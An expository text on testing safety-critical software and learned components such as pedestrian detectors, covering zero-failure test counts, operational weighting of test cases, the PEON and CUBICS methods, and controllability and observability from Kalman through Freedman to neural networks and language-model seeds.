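Suppose a component must fail in fewer than one case in 1,000. Let p be the true probability of failure in a test, and assume that p is the same for every test and that the tests are independent. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be at most 5% if the component only just misses its target, so that an unacceptable component rarely passes by luck:

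(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For p = 0.001, the result is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of thumb n ≈ 3/p.

Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a component with a failure rate of 0.001 or more would pass the whole series at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a component that has passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how likely the component was to be acceptable before the tests.

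The tester can allow one failure by adding the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.001, n is then about 4,740. The longer test is fairer to a good component, as the last column shows for one that fails only half as often as the limit:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for p = 0.001 | Chance that a component with p = 0.0005 passes |
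|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |

The tester must choose the number of allowed failures beforehand. If a failure turns up during the first 2,995 tests and the tester then decides to continue to 4,740, a component at the limit has two chances of passing, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a statistical bound that holds no matter when the tester stops, but requires somewhat more tests.

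Independence is often the weakest assumption. At ten frames per second, 2,995 images are five minutes of video, which might show only a few people. Counting each encounter with a pedestrian as one test would be more accurate than counting each frame. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also assumes equal probability "for convenience", but a detector is more likely to detect some pedestrians than others. The formula still works if the tester draws each test at random from the conditions of actual use, because p is then the average probability over those conditions.

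Testers of written software can sometimes save effort by making failures more likely. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a programmer checking whether a correction has removed an occasional failure. If the failure occurred in 1% of runs, the programmer needs 458 runs without a failure to be 99% confident that the correction worked. If a more demanding test raises that rate to 30%, 13 runs are enough. Testing a detector on hard images can expose its weaknesses in the same way, but its failure rate on those images is not its failure rate on the road.

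### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation limits the most serious failures to about one per billion hours. If each hour of operation counts as one test, p is 10⁻⁹ and the formula requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous operation, or 342 years with 1,000 vehicles running day and night. A simulator can supply hours faster, but only for the conditions it reproduces faithfully.

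Retraining makes the target even harder to reach. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software that the claim is about. The count of failure-free hours therefore restarts at zero after retraining.

So testing alone can't support such a claim, and makers also need another kind of evidence. A proof can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program proven not to fail outside a region containing a share w of all inputs. The overall failure probability is then w times the failure probability inside that region. If w is one in 1,000, the tester needs about three million tests there instead of three billion overall. This could help with brake control, but it would hardly help with a pedestrian detector, where proofs cover very little.

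Makers can also limit their claim to a short period of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before approval might number about 1,000. At the start, the approving authority needs only enough confidence for, say, the first six months with a small fleet, not for the aircraft's whole lifetime. Those months supply evidence for the next period with a larger fleet.

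The argument for aircraft relies on prior evidence that the software may have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests resemble each other, a long run of successes may just reflect their similarity. Further successes can still raise confidence if the assessor thinks the software could be free of faults. Without that belief or other evidence against this explanation, no amount of testing may be enough. An assessor can reasonably believe that a short, carefully checked program such as Brake Manager has no faults, but it would be hard to believe the same of a detector whose requirements accept a 7% miss rate.

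### Weighting tests by how often their conditions occur

So far, p has been an average over the conditions of use, and a test set estimates it correctly only if it contains those conditions in the same proportions. Suppose a car does 90% of its driving by day and 10% at night, and its detector has an error rate of 0.1% by day and 2% at night.

| | Share of use | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
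| Day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Night | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.29% |

The detector's operational error rate is 0.29%. Testing the same detector on equal numbers of day and night images would give (0.1% + 2%) / 2 = 1.05%, more than three times as much, and testing it on daytime images alone would give 0.1%.

ETSI therefore advises testers to weight each test case by how likely it is to occur. The weights should be based on the situations in which the component has to work. For a pedestrian detector, those are encounters with pedestrians, and the share of encounters that happen at night may differ from the share of driving time spent at night.

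The half-and-half test set is still useful if the tester keeps the results apart and calculates 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% afterwards. With 3,000 tests, this gives a slightly more precise estimate than 2,700 day and 300 night images, because the night result varies more. The best division is in proportion to each condition's share times √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here it assigns about a third of the tests to the night. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend the same rule, but their printed formula omits the square root and would assign more than two-thirds of the tests to the night.

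A correct average can also hide a danger. The detector in the example would meet a limit of 0.3%, but its error rate is twenty times as high at night as by day, and 69% of its errors occur in the 10% of use that takes place at night. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system is allowed to miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit.

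Real pedestrian detectors show smaller differences of this kind. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several detectors missed people more often when their legs were together than when their legs were apart. This may matter for safety, because people often stand with their legs together while waiting at a crossing. The detectors also missed people more often when they were seen from the side than from the front or back.

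The remedy is to set an error-rate limit for each group that matters and test each group separately, which requires more tests. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% both by day and at night, the tester needs 2,995 failure-free tests in each condition.

### Partition and combinatorial testing

Partition testing means dividing conditions such as speed or weather into ranges and testing examples from each. The assumption that the choice of example within a range makes no difference is called the uniformity hypothesis. Wiesbrock and Großmann's version for learned components requires only that every example in a range has the same probability of failure. They also use the hypothesis to decide when to stop dividing. If a detector does worse with children than with adults, for example, "pedestrian" is too broad and the tester should split it.

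Even a modest number of factors produces a great many combinations, so testers of written software often use combinatorial testing to reduce them. Pairwise testing, the simplest form, requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. With two times of day, two kinds of weather and two kinds of pedestrian, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Time | Weather | Pedestrian |
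|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Child |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Adult |

If a bug in written code appears whenever two particular values occur together, one of these tests will probably reveal it, however rare that pair is on the road.

For the same reason, the results can't be used to estimate an error rate. Two of the four tests take place at night, two in rain and two with a child, whatever the proportions on the road. With the detector from the previous example, a large test set built like this would again give an error rate of about 1.05% instead of 0.29%. Combinatorial tests can still find situations that need attention, but their pass rate doesn't measure how reliable the product is in use. Stopping rules that count the neurons the tests have activated don't give an error rate for the product in use either.

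Wiesbrock and Großmann showed the distortion with CenterNet, a ready-made object detector, and COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They described the images with four classes: person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory. They then drew test sets of equal size, some at random and others to cover all combinations of two, three or four values. The more combinations a set had to cover, the less it resembled the original data. None of the combinatorial sets reproduced the quality figures the developers had reported.

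### Probabilistic models of the operational design domain

To correct the proportions, a tester needs a description of the operational design domain that includes how often each thing occurs. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. An ontology is a formal list of the things that can occur, with their properties and relations. A PEON divides all possible situations into classes, such as "tall adult, at night, in rain", and gives each class a probability. The tester samples classes according to these probabilities and then makes or finds an image for each.

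They tried this on a network trained on a collection called PETA to recognise attributes of pedestrians. The developers' accuracy figure was about 0.955. Test sets that weighted every property equally gave a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each property separately brought the result much closer to the developers' figure, and it made little difference whether the researchers took the frequencies from PETA or estimated them from public statistics and experience. Including connections between properties, such as age and height, improved the result further.

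The result supports using rough estimates rather than equal weights. The researchers showed only that a well-proportioned sample reproduces the developers' own figure. They selected all their test images from the training data, so the result doesn't show that the method predicts performance on a street.

They also give a rule for ending a test. To check a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, they require 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. This rule is lenient, because a component with a true failure rate of 5.5% would fail about 513 times on average and so would pass roughly half the time.

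Wiesbrock's report of September 2026 describes a way to build such a model with less work. The modeller states how common each property is by itself and describes the connections between properties with simple functions. A program then calculates the joint probabilities. This avoids a table with a probability for every combination of weather, track, signals and vehicles, which would be too large to fill in or maintain.

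His example is an automatic train. The modeller enters the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, and builds each track out of three to seven sections, each with a length and a curvature. High-speed lines have longer and straighter sections, so the modeller marks the connection between type of line and curvature as "linear". The program can then draw a random track with signals, road crossings and weather, and pass it to a simulator. The modeller can also use the same model to reweight old test results or to check whether training data have the right proportions, if the data include some examples of each class.

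Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit two risks, that of accepting a component at the failure limit p₀ and that of rejecting one whose true rate p is only half as high:

n ≥ (z₁₋α · √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting the good component, β is the risk of accepting the bad one, and z is a value from the normal distribution, 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 0.001, p = 0.0005 and both risks at 5%, n is about 31,500. The failure-free test with 2,995 cases has the same 5% risk of accepting the bad component, but it rejects this good component 78% of the time.

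All these calculations assume that the ontology is complete, that its probabilities are right and that the failure rate is uniform within each class. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve such a uniform division systematically, but argues that an approximation is better than none. His railway model also leaves out some obvious connections, such as cars usually slowing down near a crossing. An earlier project used a rudimentary model to generate tests of object detection on railways. Wiesbrock says the next step is to try the new technique thoroughly on a concrete AI system and compare it with conventional methods.

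### CUBICS

A PEON sets the proportions before testing. CUBICS, a method published by Herd, Kelly and Trapp in August 2026, collects results separately for each situation and records how much evidence supports each estimate. They designed it mainly for data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without influencing the driving.

The tester first divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk". For every situation, CUBICS counts r successes and s failures and calculates an expected success rate E and an uncertainty u:

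E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)  and  u = W / (r + s + W)

The number a is the success rate the tester assumes before seeing any data, and W sets how much weight this assumption gets. Herd and colleagues use a = 0.5 and W = 2, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no data, u is 1, and it falls towards zero as results accumulate. If the vehicle can't tell which situation it is in, CUBICS divides the result between the possible situations. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

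Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operations in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on a large collection of American driving images called BDD100K and checked how many of the labelled people it found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
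| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The detector performed poorly in fog, which the overall figure of 0.653 does not show. Herd and colleagues emphasise how little evidence there is for fog and recommend more tests or a restriction on use. The evidence of poor performance is stronger than the small count suggests. If the detector really found 65.3% of people in fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be less than one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but several of these people may have appeared in the same few images.

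The starting assumption, a, matters when data are scarce. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but leaves the estimate for clear days at 0.650. The data contained only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple percentage would be 0%, whereas CUBICS gives 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog became too favourable, and even a small share of wrong assignments had a visible effect.

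CUBICS can also combine the results for each situation into one success rate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, the combined success rate was again 0.653, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the simple total, because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they arise.

Like a PEON, CUBICS assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. It also counts every miss equally, although missing a person right in front of the car is worse than missing a distant one behind a tree. It gives old results as much weight as new ones, so its estimates can lag if the component's performance changes.

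The number of situations is another obstacle. Ten factors with three values each produce 59,049 situations. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% in every situation, a tester would need 2,995 failure-free tests of each, or about 177 million in total. Herd and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model to limit this growth, but have not yet built one.

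## What controllability and observability mean

A tester who needs 2,995 encounters in fog has to produce each one and then find out what the component did. Controllability is how easy the first task is, and observability is how easy the second is. Both terms come from control theory and reached software through circuit testing. Their meanings changed along the way, so a learned component can meet one definition of a term and fail another.

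### Heating a room and reading a thermometer

Rudolf Kalman introduced controllability and observability in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He had in mind systems such as cars, aircraft and chemical reactors, where engineers can change some quantities, called inputs, and measure others, called outputs. A system's state at a given moment is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict what the system will do later, given the inputs still to come.

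Kalman calls a state controllable if some input can bring the system from that state to zero in finite time. If every state is controllable, the system is completely controllable. A system is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out its state from the outputs.

Suppose a room has a heater and a thermometer, and a sealed shed nearby has neither. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the room and the shed, measured in degrees above the outside air. The heater's output is u and the thermometer reading is y. With a dash for the change per hour, the system is:

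x₁' = −x₁ + u,  x₂' = −2x₂,  y = x₁

The room loses heat and gains some from the heater, while the shed only loses heat. In matrix form, the equations are x' = Ax + bu and y = cx, where A has −1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, b = (1, 0) and c = (1, 0).

Kalman's test for controllability starts with b, the direction in which the input pushes the state. The vector Ab is the direction in which the system's own behaviour then carries that push. A system with n state variables is completely controllable exactly when b, Ab, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b are linearly independent, which means that their combinations cover every direction in the state space. Here Ab = (−1, 0) = −b, so the two vectors have rank 1 instead of the required 2, and the system is not completely controllable.

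The test for observability has the same form but uses the vectors c, cA, …, cAⁿ⁻¹. The first vector gives what the thermometer shows directly, and the second what its rate of change adds. Since cA = (−1, 0), the rank is again 1. The heater can't change the shed's temperature, and the thermometer can't show it. If the shed starts at 5 degrees, it will be at 0.68 an hour later regardless of the heater setting.

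A quantity can be observable without having its own sensor. If the heater stood in the shed and warm air leaked from there into the room, the equations might be:

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂,  x₂' = −2x₂ + u,  y = x₁

Now b = (0, 1) and Ab = (1, −2) are independent, and so are c = (1, 0) and cA = (−1, 1). The heater affects both temperatures, and anyone can calculate the shed's temperature from the room's thermometer, because x₂ = y' + y.

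According to Friedland's *Controllability and Observability*, Kalman showed that every linear system of this kind divides into four parts, according to whether the input affects a part and whether the output shows it. The sealed shed is in the part with neither property. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) shows that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable, which is the consequence that matters most to testers. Someone who turns the heater up and down and reads the thermometer will get the same results whether the shed is hot, cold or missing, however often they repeat the test.

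This is harmless as long as the shed cools. If the shed were on fire, with x₂' = +2x₂, an excess of a thousandth of a degree would grow to 22 degrees in five hours, and the thermometer in the room would not show the rise.

### Points inside a circuit

Chip makers needed the two notions for points inside a circuit that are not connected to a pin. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Carlan, 1982) gives two conditions for testing such a node. The test must set the node to a value at which the fault makes a difference, and it must carry the resulting error to an output.

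For example, suppose a circuit has inputs a, b and c. An AND gate combines a and b at the internal node N, and an OR gate combines N and c to give the output. If a defect holds N at 0, only one of the eight possible inputs reveals it, which is a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The tester must set a and b to 1 because N would then be 1 in a working circuit, and c to 0 because otherwise the output is 1 regardless of N.

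Engineers wrote programs to score nodes for these two kinds of difficulty. SCOAP, from Sandia Laboratories, roughly counts the values that a tester must fix, plus one for each gate on the way. In the example, setting N to 1 scores 3 and observing N scores 2. TMEAS, from Bell Laboratories, uses a scale from 0 to 1 and averages over the possible inputs. The two programs can give quite different impressions of the same gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. For one with eight inputs, TMEAS gives a controllability of 1/128, which makes it look very hard to control. SCOAP gives a score of 9 for producing a 0 and 2 for producing a 1. Carlan considers SCOAP's figures closer to what people mean by controllability, and they suit a tester who can choose the inputs.

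Designers can also add connections for the tester. Running a 32-bit counter through all its states takes about 4.29 billion pulses. If designers divide it into four 8-bit stages, each with its own test input, each stage needs at most 256 pulses. Another method, called scan, links the circuit's memory elements into a chain during testing, so the tester can shift any state in and read any state out through one or two extra pins. The shifting takes time, and Carlan thought scan impractical for memory chips with thousands of elements.

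### Freedman's definitions for software

Written programs have hidden states too, often in places the tester doesn't know about. *Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) therefore adapted the two notions to functions in code. One example function takes a number and should return red, yellow or green. In a series of tests, the input 0 first gives red and later gives green, while yellow never appears.

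Freedman calls the changing answer to the same input an input inconsistency. It suggests that the output depends on something the tester hasn't identified. The missing yellow is an output inconsistency. The function may be unable to return yellow, it may return yellow only in some hidden state, or the specification may be wrong to list yellow. Neither inconsistency proves that the program has a fault, but both make testing harder.

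His two formal conditions exclude these cases. A function F is observable if

F(B) ≠ F(A) implies B ≠ A

A function is observable if the same input always gives the same output. It is controllable if the outputs it can produce are exactly those its specification lists. Freedman calls a function with both properties domain testable.

His first example is a function F that multiplies its input by a global variable, a value that other parts of the program can change. F(3) is 0 when the variable is 0 and 6 when it is 2. The function isn't observable, because a tester who knows only the input can't predict the output.

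The second example returns x mod 3, the remainder when x is divided by 3, but its declaration allows it to return any whole number from zero up. It is observable because each x always gives the same remainder, but it isn't controllable, since no input produces a 7. A function that returns random numbers is controllable if it can return every permitted number, but it isn't observable, because its input doesn't determine which number it returns.

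Freedman also describes observability informally, and there his wording differs. He writes that a component is observable if "distinct outputs are observed for distinct inputs". Taken literally, this would require every input to have its own output, and x mod 3 would fail because 0 and 3 both give 0. Since he counts x mod 3 as observable, his formal condition is the one to use. (His corollary also appears to swap the two conditions, linking a lack of observability to output inconsistencies and a lack of controllability to input inconsistencies.)

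Freedman's formal condition for observability also differs from Kalman's. Kalman's requires that someone can infer the hidden state from the outputs, while Freedman's requires that no hidden state affect the outputs. The heated room without the shed is observable in Kalman's sense because the thermometer shows its whole state. But if a tester lists only the heater setting as an input, the room isn't observable in Freedman's sense, because the reading also depends on how warm the room was at the start.

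#### Extensions and their cost

A programmer can modify a function to meet the conditions, and Freedman calls the result an extension. An observable extension makes the hidden state an explicit input. The first example becomes F(x, g) = x · g, and the tester supplies the value of g. A controllable extension corrects the list of permitted outputs, so x mod 3 gets the range 0 to 2.

The measure of how much an observable extension adds is

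Ob = log₂(|T₁| · |T₂| · … · |Tₙ|)

where |Tᵢ| is the number of values that the i-th new input can take. The result is the number of extra yes-or-no inputs, and an exhaustive test grows by a factor of 2 to that power. A similar formula for controllability, Ct, uses the outputs that the programmer has to change. Both measures are zero for a function that already meets the conditions.

Freedman gives the example of a procedure that prints a character. Its behavior depends on the current column, line, page and file. With 30 columns, 66 lines, 10 pages and 2 files, it has 39,600 hidden states, so Ob is about 15.3. Freedman gives 21.7 because he also counts the 84 possible characters, although the character is already an input to the original procedure.

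Extensions have a drawback that Freedman points out himself. The version that the tester examines may differ from the version that users get.

#### An experiment with eight students

Freedman tried to show that his definitions save work. Eight undergraduates first translated an existing text-formatting program into a language of their choice and tested it for 15 known errors. They then designed the program from scratch and tested it again. Four wrote a specification that met his conditions, and the other four did not.

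To allow for differences in speed between students, Freedman divided each student's redesign time by their translation time. The average ratio was 0.73 in the first group and 0.99 in the second, so he concluded that the better specification saved 27% of the time.

The evidence is weak. The students reported their own hours, and one person in the second group had a ratio of 0.625, equal to the best in the first. Another took 40% longer on the redesign than on the translation, which raised the second group's average considerably. Eight ratios can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and in seven of these the first group's average is at or below the observed one. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result about 10% of the time.

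### Binder's broader usage

Most software testers use "controllability" and "observability" more loosely than Freedman does. Their usage comes largely from Robert Binder, who wrote about object-oriented programs in 1994. According to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Controllability and Observability*, both of Binder's terms cover the work of setting up and running tests. Controllability also includes how far testers can make each feature respond to the tests, and observability includes how far they can verify the response.

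Controllability and observability are matters of degree and effort, so a better tool can improve them without any change to the program. Mouchawrab, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *A measurement framework for object-oriented software testability*, report some of Binder's advice on improving both. Testers gain control by writing drivers, which call the component under test, and stubs, which stand in for other components it needs. They gain observability from assertions, which are checks inside the code that signal when a stated condition is false. Binder also proposed several numerical measures of testability, but Mouchawrab and colleagues found that he gave no evidence linking these measures to testability.

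Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018) reviewed 208 papers in *A survey on software testability* and found that observability and controllability were the most common testability factors. Observability was named in 101 papers and controllability in 82 (another passage of the survey gives 86). Some papers define testability as the ease of carrying out tests, and about as many define it as the ease of revealing faults. Garousi and colleagues recommend a definition that includes both.

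Binder's mention of verifying the response matters a great deal for learned components. A tester may see every box that a pedestrian detector draws and still have no labels to compare them with. This is poor observability in Binder's sense, but it doesn't affect observability in Freedman's. It helps to treat the missing oracle as a problem separate from observability, because better logging can't supply one.

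### Faults that run without showing

Even in written code with a perfect oracle, a fault can stay hidden through many tests. According to Mouchawrab and colleagues, Jeffrey Voas and Keith Miller therefore define testability as the probability that a program will fail on its next test run if it contains a fault. The program fails only if the faulty line runs and produces a wrong value that reaches an output.

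Suppose a fault in SMIRK's Radar Logic makes every calculated time to collision 10% too long. At 70 km/h and 70 metres, the program calculates 3.96 seconds instead of 3.6, which is still below the four-second limit, so it correctly raises the alarm. At 90 metres it calculates 5.1 seconds instead of 4.6 and correctly stays silent. It wrongly stays silent only if the true time is between 3.64 and 4 seconds, which at this speed means a distance of about 71 to 78 metres.

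The faulty line runs and gives a wrong time in every test. Yet if a tester chooses distances at random between 0 and 200 metres and looks only at the alarm, just 3.5% of the tests will fail. A tester who can also read the calculated time will notice the error at once. Voas compared this with adding pins to a chip so that engineers can see its internal signals, as Garousi and colleagues describe. In software, checks on the values of internal variables serve the same purpose.

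A program can meet Freedman's conditions and still have this problem. The alarm depends only on distance and speed, and it can be either on or off, so the faulty program is observable and controllable in his sense. The problem arises because the last step reduces a number to a yes or no, which hides most of the error.

Voas and Miller estimate their probability by planting small artificial faults throughout a program and counting how often tests reveal them. Real faults could go undetected in the places where tests rarely reveal planted ones, so testers should concentrate on those places. Mouchawrab and colleagues object that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests and that trying every possible location can require a very large number of runs.

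A detector also reduces many numbers to a few boxes, so errors in its activations can disappear in the same way. But a tester who reads the time to collision knows what it should be, while usually nobody knows what a particular neuron's activation should be.

### Learned components under Freedman's definitions

Suppose a classifier with fixed parameters labels each image "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "neither". It is observable in Freedman's sense because the same image always gets the same label. If each label has at least one image that produces it, the classifier is also controllable, and therefore domain testable. A tester may still have no way to know which labels are right for new images.

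These conditions do not measure quality. A program that added up all the pixel values, divided the sum by three and chose a label according to the remainder would also pass, because it would give consistent answers and could produce all three labels. Freedman designed the conditions to expose hidden state and badly specified outputs. For most of the programs he had in mind, someone could work out the expected result.

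His definition of controllability is also too weak for testing a learned component. It requires only that a suitable input exist, not that anyone can find it or that a camera could record it. An image that makes the classifier output "cyclist" might look like noise to a person. To test how the classifier handles cyclists at dusk, the tester has to create that scene, for instance in a simulator.

Even the formal condition becomes hard to check when outputs are more complex. If the specification allows a detector to output any set of boxes, the detector almost certainly can't produce all of them. A programmer can see from the code which outputs are possible for x mod 3 and correct the declaration, but nobody can work out a detector's possible outputs by reading its parameters.

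Some systems with learned components have hidden state, and Freedman's approach works well for them. A tracker has a memory, so a detector combined with a tracker may respond differently to the same image at different times. If the tester counts only the current image as the input, the combination isn't observable. An observable extension would add the tracker's memory as a second input. The tester could then set the memory directly and repeat any situation exactly, instead of replaying a whole drive to reach it.

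#### Language models and random seeds

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. In ordinary use, a program picks one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, so the system isn't observable if the tester treats the question as the only input.

The random numbers aren't truly random. The program computes them from a starting number called the seed. Making the seed an input gives an observable extension:

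reply = f(prompt, seed)

The same prompt and seed give the same reply if everything else stays the same. Changing the model, its settings or any hidden instructions the provider adds can also alter the reply, so a careful tester records those as inputs too.

Knowing the seed helps a tester repeat and investigate a failure, but it doesn't make the system more reliable. If 3% of the possible replies to a prompt are unacceptable, a test with a single fixed seed has a 97% chance of passing, and if it passes once, it will pass every time. With 100 different seeds, the chance that no bad reply appears is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester can't try every seed, since a 32-bit seed has about 4.29 billion values and gives an Ob of 32 for this input alone.

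Some testers avoid the problem by switching off the random draw and always taking the most probable piece of text. This makes the replies more repeatable, but if users get randomly drawn replies, the tester has examined a different system from the one they use. Freedman saw the same drawback in extensions.

### Reachable and observable directions in a network

In July 2026, Hamadouche and Hussain used notions much closer to Kalman's to find out how many neurons a neural network needs. Their paper, *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, treats the network's layers as successive moments in time. The activations of one layer are the state at that moment, and the next layer computes the next state from them.

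Kalman's tests don't apply directly, because a network isn't linear and nobody steers its layers with a control signal. Hamadouche and Hussain replace the control signal with a collection of example inputs. A direction in a layer counts as reachable if the activations vary along it from one example to the next. A direction is a particular combination of the layer's neurons. To measure the variation, they record the vector of activations h for N examples, subtract the average μ, and calculate the covariance matrix:

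G_c = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

For observability, they calculate how strongly each output score reacts to a tiny change in each activation. These sensitivities form a table called the Jacobian, J, for each example. Averaging over the examples gives

G_o = (1/N) · Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

A direction scores highly in G_o if a small push along it changes the outputs a lot. A third matrix, G_c^½ · G_o · G_c^½, combines the two properties. In the simplest case, where the neurons vary independently and affect different outputs, it just multiplies the two scores:

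| Neuron | Variance across the examples | Squared effect on the outputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Neuron 2's activation varies a lot between examples but doesn't affect the outputs. Neuron 3 would affect the outputs strongly if its activation varied, but it is the same for every example. Only neuron 1 contributes to the differences between outputs.

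In a real layer, the researchers count the smallest number of directions that together account for 99.99% of a matrix's total. They tried this on two simple networks, one for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the hidden layers | 1,024 | 4,608 |
| Reachable directions | 998 | 4,319 |
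| Observable directions | 661 | 2,199 |
| Directions by the combined measure | 277 | 1,339 |
| Accuracy of the full network | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Accuracy when confined to the combined directions | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Accuracy of a new network of the reduced size | 95.45% | 54.44% |

Nearly all directions were reachable, but far fewer affected the output. The reason is clearest in the last hidden layer, which in the MNIST network has 256 neurons that feed ten output scores through fixed weights. At most ten independent directions can change those scores, and the method found exactly ten. An error in any of the other 246 directions would not affect the output, so it would do no harm unless something else used those activations.

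The best evidence that the measure identifies something real is that the original networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in both cases when confined to the combined directions. The new networks are weaker evidence. Hamadouche and Hussain trained them from scratch, with 73% fewer parameters for MNIST and 83% fewer for CIFAR-10. These networks performed about as well as the full ones, which shows that smaller networks were sufficient for the tasks. But the researchers didn't compare them with networks of the same total size with layer widths chosen differently, so the calculated widths may not have mattered much.

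The study was about compression. The researchers didn't plant faults or check whether tests miss more failures in directions with low scores. Kalman's tests give a definite answer for a whole linear system, whereas the study's scores depend on the chosen examples and on how the network reacts to very small changes. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that a set of tests activates but doesn't measure those neurons' effect on the output.

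A tester would also have to use the scores differently from someone who wants a smaller network. In the small example, neuron 3 is useless by the combined measure because it never varied, so someone compressing the network would drop it. But the outputs are more sensitive to neuron 3 than to either of the others, and the collected examples don't show what happens when it changes, so a tester should look for realistic images that activate it differently. Hamadouche and Hussain acknowledge that their method may underestimate directions that become important when the inputs change.

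## Controlling the conditions of a test

A pedestrian detector is almost perfectly controllable in the narrow sense that a tester can set each of the 921,600 numbers in a 640 by 480 colour image to any of 256 values. But requirements describe scenes, such as "a child half hidden by a van at dusk", and a tester cannot enter a scene directly. A vast number of pixel arrays would show this scene, and nearly all others show nothing recognisable.

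Testers therefore set the scene and let something else produce the pixels:

x = R(s)

Here s is the list of scene settings, such as the child's position and the height of the sun, and x is the resulting image. R can be a real street with a real camera, a simulator, or a network that generates images. Testing methods differ in how much of s the tester can choose and in how closely R matches a real street.

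### Four ways to produce a scene

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, runs a test similar to the example. A child-sized dummy moves out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h while the test car approaches. The camera, the brakes and the light are real, but the tester has to wait for dusk. At six runs an evening, 2,995 runs would take 16 months.

A recording from the road is even more realistic, since the child is real too. But the tester can only choose among recorded scenes and can't change them, for example by moving the van half a metre to the left.

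In a simulator, the tester can move a van, repeat a run and put the sun wherever it is needed, but can use only the objects and effects that the simulator's makers have modelled. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners judge a simulator by what it is used to test. One that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be useless for testing what its camera detects.

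Generative networks need no hand-built model of each object. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese car maker Xiaomi, describes a network that produces matching video for seven cameras, of scenes such as a horse appearing in city traffic or a snow-covered road at night. The tester has less control than with a simulator, because the video may not match the request. If the tester asks for a child behind the van and the network draws the child in front of it, both the image and the expected result are wrong.

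| Method | What the tester can set | What differs from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | Positions and speeds, but light and weather only by waiting | Dummies instead of people, and a tidy track |
| Replayed recording | Only which recording to use | Very little, until the system acts differently from the recorded car |
| Simulation | Anything the makers have modelled | Images, sensors, vehicle motion and other road users |
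| Generated images | Anything the tester can describe, with no guarantee that the result matches | Images and motion, in ways that are hard to list |

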